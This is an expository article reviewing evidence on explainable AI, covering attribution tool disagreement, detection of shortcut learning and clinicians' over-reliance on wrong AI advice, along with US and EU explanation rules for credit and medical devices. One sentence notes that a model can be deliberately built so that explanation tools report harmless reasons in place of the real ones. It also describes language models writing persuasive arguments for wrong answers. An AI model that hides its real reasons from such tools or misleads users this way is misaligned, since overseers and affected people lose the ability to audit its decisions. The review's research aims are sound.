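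Some of this disagreement is harmless because the tools measure different things. Suppose a risk score is 0.5 × late payments − 0.1 × monthly income in thousands of dollars, and an applicant has one late payment and earns $6,000 a month. The gradient ranks late payments first, since 0.5 is larger than 0.1. Multiplying each coefficient by its input ranks income first, since 0.6 is larger than 0.5. Both calculations are correct, but a bank that tells the applicant "the main reason" has to choose which ranking to use.

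Agreement between explanation tools can also mislead. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input consistently agreed in these experiments, but for a weighted sum with a baseline of zero they are the same calculation, so their agreement there adds no evidence. When Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers conflicting explanations and asked how they chose between them, 86% of the answers amounted to a personal rule of thumb or "don't know".

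Explanations from a single tool can also conflict. Poolpol and colleagues cite earlier studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues in which invisible changes to an image altered its saliency map.

Adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.001, which no user would notice. But it adds cos(1000x) to the slope, and this term swings between −1 and +1 as x changes by about 0.003. Two almost identical patients could then have almost the same predicted risk but opposite gradients. An explanation based on the gradient can therefore be accurate about the model at one point and still be useless to a doctor. SmoothGrad removes most of this variation by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, but the result describes the model's average behaviour near the patient's values, not its behaviour at those exact values.

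Explanation tools can misreport a model's reasons by accident or because of an outside attack. A developer can also deliberately build a model so that these tools report harmless reasons for its decisions instead of the real ones.

### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Hospitals would most like an explanation tool to reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such tools can do this by training networks to depend on a known artefact. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates a child's stage of development. In one version, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. In others, the artefact was a striped pattern or a slight blur of the background.

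To confirm that a network depended on an artefact, they added the artefact to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as dependent if it moved more than 85% of these images to the class linked to the artefact. For a normal network, this share had to stay below 10% for every artefact and class.

The first type of explanation was feature attribution. The researchers compared heatmaps using a similarity score. A score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. For a network that relies on the tag, the ideal heatmap highlights only the tag.

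| Hand X-rays with the tag artefact | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network, tagged image: similarity to ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged image: similarity to the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dependent and normal network, untagged image: similarity to each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

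The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network used it. But they also highlighted it to a fair degree when the network didn't use it, so a developer could easily conclude wrongly that the network was relying on the tag.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged images, which the last row covers. On these, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, while the other three methods gave different ones. A hospital normally couldn't see that difference, because it has one network and no clean version to compare it with. A map of an untagged hand also can't highlight the tag. With the blur, all four methods performed poorly even on images that contained it.

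In the second family, the user collects examples of a concept, such as images with a tag, and a method called TCAV measures how strongly the network's output responds to that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, TCAV gave similar results for the dependent and normal networks.

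The third family of tools ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When a network depended on the artefact, images containing it rose in the ranking, even when the artefact was the blur. But the user had to start from a test image that contained the artefact and then recognise what the top-ranked images had in common.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network. Only the group that used TCAV and was warned about possible artefacts conclusively rejected networks that depended on them. Its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for people who were warned but saw no explanation.

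### The reply

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the way Adebayo and colleagues measured success. They applied the similarity scores to two invented heatmap methods, one perfect and one that produced pure noise. On images without the artefact, the two methods scored almost the same, with 0.991 for the perfect method and 0.996 for the noise.

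Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 dependent and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could recognise dependence in the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
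|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

With 3D shapes, the classifier almost perfectly identified the networks that depended on the artefact, even from heatmaps of images that had no artefact and belonged to unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

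The explanations therefore contained information about the shortcut, so calling them ineffective is too strong if it means that they contained none. But the classifier was trained on 70 networks that depended on the artefact it was looking for, an advantage no hospital has. The artefact was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out in the images. Toy shapes are also far simpler than X-rays. The two papers largely agree on the case of a person looking at heatmaps of one network.

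### What the tools are good for

Explanation tools are much more useful to a developer who already has a specific suspicion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. It classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and the heatmaps clearly highlighted the background. The tools did not help with mislabelled training images, another common fault. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the heatmaps for those images looked much the same as with the right label.

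The 2022 experiments suggest that a developer using a heatmap for this purpose needs images that contain the suspected artefact and has to request the map for the class she thinks the artefact predicts. Since heatmaps can highlight a tag that the network ignores, she should then test the suspicion directly by adding the tag to other images and counting how many the network then classifies differently. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which of their networks depended on an artefact, and it works for a blur as well as for a tag.

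The direct test needs no explanation tool, so a heatmap is mainly useful for suggesting what to test. Looking at maps one by one won't suggest a feature that people can't see. For instance, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan using features that doctors generally can't identify. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) therefore uses statistical comparisons of image-region rankings to find which regions are linked to such an attribute. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, and report that this exposed patch-based shortcuts that ordinary attributions missed.

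Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation is useful for debugging only if a test could prove it wrong. "The network looks at the corner" is too vague to test, but a developer can test the claim that "adding this tag will move most X-rays into the youngest class." If only two in a hundred move, the developer can drop the idea, even if the heatmap strongly highlights the tag.

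## Do explanations help people notice a wrong output?

The explanations that most tools produce rarely help people notice that a model is wrong. In most experiments, heatmaps and lists of important features either made no clear difference or made people more willing to accept the model's output, whether it was right or wrong. Results were more promising when people could check the explanation themselves, or when it also gave reasons against the output.

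A developer who suspects that a model relies on a shortcut can alter hundreds of images and measure how the outputs change. A doctor or loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model based on one case, one output and perhaps an explanation. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance.

### Acceptance of right and wrong outputs

Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. Suppose also that adding explanations raises the share of right outputs that users accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong outputs they accept from 40% to 50%.

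| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 78 | 86 |

The last row assumes a yes-or-no question, where rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer. With explanations, users make eight more correct decisions but reject only 50% of the wrong outputs, down from 60%. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy would miss this drop and call the explanations a success.

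The difference between the two acceptance rates is 40 percentage points in both columns. The explanations have therefore made users more trusting but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Whether the extra trust pays off depends on how often the model is right:

change in correct decisions = share of right outputs × rise in their acceptance − share of wrong outputs × rise in their acceptance

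If explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong outputs by 10 percentage points, people's accuracy rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8 points, when the model is right 90% of the time, and does not change when it is right half the time. Researchers often make a third or a half of the outputs wrong to collect enough errors, so overall accuracy in such an experiment is a poor guide to accuracy in a hospital whose model is usually right. The separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs are a better guide, although people may be less watchful when errors are rare.

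### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran one of the largest experiments with clinicians, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the failure. They judged two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps as explanations of the predictions.

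The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The table shows the change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0%.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
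|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have prevented as much as two-thirds of the loss in accuracy or made it slightly worse, but they did not fully restore it. The heatmaps highlighted bones, which are evidently the wrong place to look for pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap is meant to communicate before they can use it to find a fault.

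*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations in words. The researchers asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each choice scored 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (poor), based on five specialists' ratings of the drugs for that patient. Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. The researchers then added recommendations, supposedly from machine-learning models, and made one in three of them wrong.

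| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty ("based on patients' ICD-9 codes", a set of diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Specialists' rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the advice was wrong, the list of facts gave the lowest score and was the only version to score significantly below 0.357. But its score was not clearly lower than the 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a list does not fix over-reliance, but only weak evidence that it makes the problem worse.

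The list may have failed because of its content. In one case, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom the specialists preferred other drugs. A clinician could confirm that every fact on such a list was true of the patient without learning that the drug was a poor choice. A rule of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia, connects a fact about the patient to the drug. When the advice was wrong, the rules had the highest score, though the difference could be due to chance.

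The clinicians also made little use of good advice. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but when the advice was right they scored 0.384, hardly better than they did alone. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians who reported more familiarity tended to score lower and feel more confident. The researchers recruited mainly through social media, and a fifth of the participants claimed extreme familiarity. That share is surprisingly high, so the self-ratings may not be reliable. Clinicians who reject almost every recommendation avoid relying too much on the model, but they also gain little from it when it is right.

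A third experiment gave a similar result for wrong outputs. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) showed 18 photographs of children to 31 medical geneticists, who diagnose genetic syndromes partly from facial features. The geneticists first gave a diagnosis alone, then saw a network's prediction and could change their answer. Thirteen also saw saliency maps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.3 points without these explanations and 20.5 points with them.

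The maps may have affected confidence, however. On a five-point scale, confidence after a wrong prediction fell by 0.15 points in the group with maps and by 0.06 in the group without. After a right prediction, it rose by 0.41 with maps and by 0.30 without. Confidence matched the correctness of the prediction slightly better with maps, even though the diagnoses were no more accurate. If the difference is real, it would be useful in a clinic where doctors who are unsure ask a colleague, but the groups had only 13 and 18 people, so it may be due to chance.

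### When there is nothing to explain

Radiologists can follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

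Experience therefore helped somewhat, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. Sánchez warns that the figures don't apply to ordinary screening, because an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

A model can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But it concerns the most serious mistake in screening, and explanations are poorly suited to preventing it because, when the model marks nothing, the reader has no highlighted region to question.

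Readers can over-rely on a model and still find more cancers with it if it is right often enough, so none of this shows that AI support harms patients on balance. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez also reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, versus 5.0 with standard reading, and the number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not rise.

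### Do people use the explanations they get?

An explanation can only expose an error if the user looks at it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a safe or unsafe AI recommendation alongside four kinds of explanation, and the doctors could revise their doses.

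The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself. The average for the explanations rose only from 75 to 94, and the study was too small to show whether that was more than chance. The doctors' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were also much further from the AI's dose when its advice was unsafe. They may have recognised a dangerous dose from their own training and had little need of an explanation. How useful they rated each explanation was unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

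Many researchers nevertheless measure ratings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and clinicians found them useful in 20 of 22. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected users from wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the model's output in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. In the study with mixed results, explanations raised confidence in both right and wrong predictions.

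More trust helps only if people trust the correct outputs, so the favourable ratings can't replace the missing tests. The evidence is also weak overall. About two-thirds of the 51 studies included ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

Two of the better studies in the review suggest that clinicians gain much more from predictions than from explanations. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, a model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. In an emergency department, 45 doctors used a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps on real patients and didn't change any of their diagnoses. The retinal reader study described earlier also found a clear gain from the predictions, while the explanation boxes mainly saved time.

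People sometimes respond to what an explanation contains. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared insulin doses set by eight doctors with doses chosen by specialists. The doctors' average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw a list of reasons. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 was not significant, and less experienced doctors accounted for most of the improvement.

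In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they made no medical sense, left the AI's dose as it was, and did not tell the doctors. The benefit of the AI's help shrank or reversed, especially for the less experienced doctors.

He and colleagues take this as a warning about poor explanations. It also suggests that the doctors read the explanations, because they could not otherwise have reacted to them. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may come from doctors sensibly becoming less sure of a dose that came with absurd reasons. The experiment tested bad reasons for ordinary advice, not whether an honest explanation helps doctors notice a dangerous dose.

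Users may not understand even an accurate explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves on a graph, using highlights meant to show which part of the curve had determined the classification. Predictions were less accurate when the highlighting overlapped the true region by only 70% or 55%. But even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted the AI's choices well above chance. A hospital that replaces an unfaithful explanation tool with a faithful one still has to test whether its staff understand the new one.

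### Explanations that people can check

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments with explanations, which recruited 4,302 online workers in 2019. Each worker read a sentence from a radiology report and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. Some also saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the words on which the AI had based it, such as "normal" and "clear". Three workers judged each sentence under each condition, and the study took the majority answer.

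For sentences that workers misjudged without AI, the explanations helped in both situations:

| AI's prediction | Correct, prediction only | Correct, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

The second row is rare evidence that a simple explanation can help people notice a wrong output. Genc and colleagues report that workers often reached the right answer when the AI had called a sentence abnormal because of irrelevant words such as "left" or "canal". Anyone can see that "left" is not a sign of disease. In the respiratory-failure experiment, a heatmap highlighted the bones, which were just as irrelevant, but a clinician had to know how to interpret a heatmap to realise this.

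The averages in the paper suggest that the second row is based on only about 50 majority decisions, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The separate tests for right and wrong predictions also leave out the sentences that workers could judge correctly without help. Over-reliance does the most damage on those sentences, because the AI can lead workers to change a right answer to a wrong one.

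In the regression results, explanations had a large and significant effect when the AI's confidence was low, and an effect close to zero when it was high. The abstract reports the opposite, that explanations work better when the AI is confident. The regression results are also more plausible, since a model with low confidence is more likely to give reasons that look weak.

Checking an answer is harder when the explanation is a fluent argument, and large language models can write a persuasive argument for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed participants such a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance examination. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged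 eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement.

| Explanation shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the model's working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

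Arguments for and against an answer were best at preventing people from accepting wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and the model's working persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. Showing the full working raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the two-sided arguments did.

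All these differences are uncertain. With 25 people in each group, each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 14 points. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. It is consistent, though, with the review by Ud Din and colleagues, in which the two studies that found protection from wrong outputs had both changed the usual format. One presented opposing explanations, like the two sides in a court case, and the other deliberately made it harder to accept an output without thinking.

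### Expertise and time

The user's knowledge helps explain why results differ so much. In the examination study, people who already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without an explanation. People who thought they could solve it given more time were right 47% of the time without an explanation and 64% with arguments on both sides. Explanations seem to help these people most, though splitting the participants this way leaves small groups. In the radiology-report experiment, explanations also had a clearer effect when workers felt unsure about a sentence.

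People with less knowledge are also easier to mislead, like the inexperienced mammogram readers and the less experienced doctors given shuffled reasons. Experts may also lose their skill at catching errors. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced Polish endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations without AI before their centres introduced it. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed.

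Users will only check an explanation if doing so is quicker than working out the answer themselves. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in a moment, but a doctor who receives a paragraph of reasoning about a complicated patient has to repeat most of the diagnosis to find the flaw. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain the results of a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test this idea, and the doctors may have asked the model poor questions.

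### Readable models and fraud analysts

In the experiments so far, people received explanations of models they could not read directly. A scorecard or short formula might help more, because the user can see the actual calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw the weights of a simple formula and others saw only its output, but the predictions were identical.

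People who saw a formula with only two features could predict its outputs better. But seeing the formula made participants worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which the researchers attributed to information overload. This result counts against the argument that staff will catch a readable model's errors. However, the participants were laypeople estimating prices, and a trained loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day may learn where it fails. A lender that relies on its officers to catch errors would need to test whether they do.

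The closest evidence from finance concerns fraud analysts, who decide whether to approve or block suspicious payments. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) had professional analysts review real transactions. The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding a model's score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations from tools such as LIME and SHAP recovered some of the lost accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions and found no evidence that the explanations helped the analysts.

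Loan officers have a harder time than doctors learning which explanations to distrust, because bad loans take so long to default and officers never find out which of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

### Changing how people see the advice

Since explanations alone do little to prevent over-reliance, designers have tried other changes to the interface, such as making users record their own decision before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance. But wrong predictions still lowered the geneticists' accuracy by about 21 points, even though they had all committed to a diagnosis before they saw the network's prediction.

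Recording the doctor's first decision also shows what the model's advice changed. If a clinic stores her answers from before and after the advice and later learns the diagnosis, it can count how often the advice turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it did the opposite. Without the first answer, the clinic can't tell whether the doctor made an error on her own or took it from the model.

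Presenting arguments on both sides can also make people accept fewer right outputs, since some of the arguments will be against them. In the examination study, people accepted 67.7% of right answers with two-sided arguments and 74.0% with one-sided ones. If the study's rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 66% of outputs correctly with two-sided arguments and about 71% with one-sided ones. They would still catch more errors with two-sided arguments, so a clinic that screens for a dangerous disease might accept the lower overall accuracy, while a lender that processes thousands of small loans might not.

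A scorecard's table shows the points an applicant gained and the points she lost, while a list of the top reasons for refusal leaves out the points she gained. Showing the complete table would take a lender little effort, but the apartment experiment is a reason to test whether loan officers then notice more errors or just feel better informed.

Many systems display a confidence score, such as "90% sure". Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which such scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but did not improve their decisions. If a model is right in nine of ten cases marked "90% sure", the user can't tell from the score which one is wrong. A biased model can also give a wrong output a high confidence score, as when it treats old age as a sign of pneumonia.

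Uncertainty is more useful for deciding who should look at a case. Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases and marks 200 as uncertain. It is wrong on 30% of those and 5% of the other 800, for a total of 100 errors. If the clinic sends the 200 uncertain cases to a second doctor who doesn't see the model's output, that doctor will independently examine 60 of the 100 cases the model got wrong. The other 40 are among the cases the model didn't mark as uncertain.

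Automatic flags for unusual inputs work in a similar way. Software compares each new case with the training data and warns the user if, say, the patient is younger than anyone in that data. The user doesn't have to work this out from a heatmap or a table of weights. The large mistakes in the apartment experiment involved unusual combinations of features, which such a flag could detect. It would not have detected the asthma problem, because asthmatic patients were common in the pneumonia records. Flags can also appear too often, and the Copenhagen dispatchers rarely acted adequately on alerts, most of which were false.

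There is little evidence that training staff, an alternative to giving them explanations, helps them notice wrong outputs. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. The half who received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but it included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse.

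An institution can measure the effect of any of these changes by including past cases with known wrong outputs in staff practice sessions. To estimate how often staff accept wrong outputs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, it needs roughly 100 judgements of such outputs, for example ten people judging ten cases each. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, collecting that many in ordinary work would take about 1,000 decisions, and the institution would have to learn the true answer to each one.

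## What must a lender or a device maker be able to show?

The main US and EU rules on lending and medical screening require a lender or device maker to give reasons for a decision, show how well the model performs, or both, depending on the rule. None of them requires a readable model. The table shows the requirements as of October 2026.

| Rule | Readable model? | Reasons for one decision? | Evidence of performance? |
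|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals (Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B) | No | Yes | No |
| US guidance for large banks on model risk | No | No | Recommended |
| EU data protection law, for automated decisions | No | Yes | Not directly |
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | No, but the lender must be able to interpret the output | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices | No, but the hospital must be able to interpret the output | No | Yes |
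| US exemption for clinical decision software | No, but a clinician must be able to review the basis of the advice | Yes, to the clinician | The maker should describe it |
| US rules for software that counts as a device | No | No | Yes |

### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell applicants why they refused them credit. Congress wanted applicants to learn, for instance, that they had changed jobs recently or already had too much debt, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons. Under the wording quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a lender can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

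Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the regulation, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

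Lenders often pick their reasons for denying credit from a sample form. An appendix to Regulation B warns them not to tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one (CustomsMobile copy, last checked for updates in August 2026). For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In circular 2022-03, it told lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse missing or vague reasons. In circular 2023-03, it warned them against relying on the sample form when the form's reasons did not fit the decision. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

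The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so lenders still owe applicants accurate and specific reasons. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

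### Credit scores and trade secrets in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. That person can ask for human review, contest the decision and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) apply these rights to credit scores.

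The first, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in legal protection. If only the lender had made the decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

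The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A credit bureau whose scores lenders rely on this heavily therefore has to explain them.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The bureau told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the bureau to also disclose the formula, her value for each factor, the ranges that earned each value, and a list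 of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, but a company can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation. The court added that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The bureau also had to explain any contradiction between her actual profile and what it had told her.

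A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The ruling therefore overrides an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. How much the authority or court can check depends on the type of model. A judge could recalculate a scorecard by hand but could not use a file of network weights without expert testing.

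Publishing a readable model may not be enough either. SCHUFA's new table has twelve criteria and probably counts as concise, but a scorecard with hundreds of rows might count as a complex formula.

### The AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except software for detecting fraud. Three of its articles, as adopted in 2024, set standards for such systems:

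- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, and to state its accuracy in the instructions.
- Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance and overrule it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with protection against adversarial examples where relevant.

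Article 13 comes closest to requiring a readable model, but it concerns interpreting the output, so a network with good documentation and reliable explanations could probably comply. Article 14 may be harder to satisfy with explanations alone, because explanations rarely helped people notice wrong outputs in experiments.

These three articles do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the articles were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply to credit scoring and other listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to medical devices and other products covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The earlier date covers software that sorts emergency calls, as the Copenhagen system did,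 because that is a listed use.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses a grace period for systems already on the market by then. These systems are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. But systems intended for use by public authorities face a final deadline in August 2030, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

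Under Article 86, someone harmed by a decision based on a credit score from a high-risk AI system can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right also covers cases where a loan officer makes the final decision.

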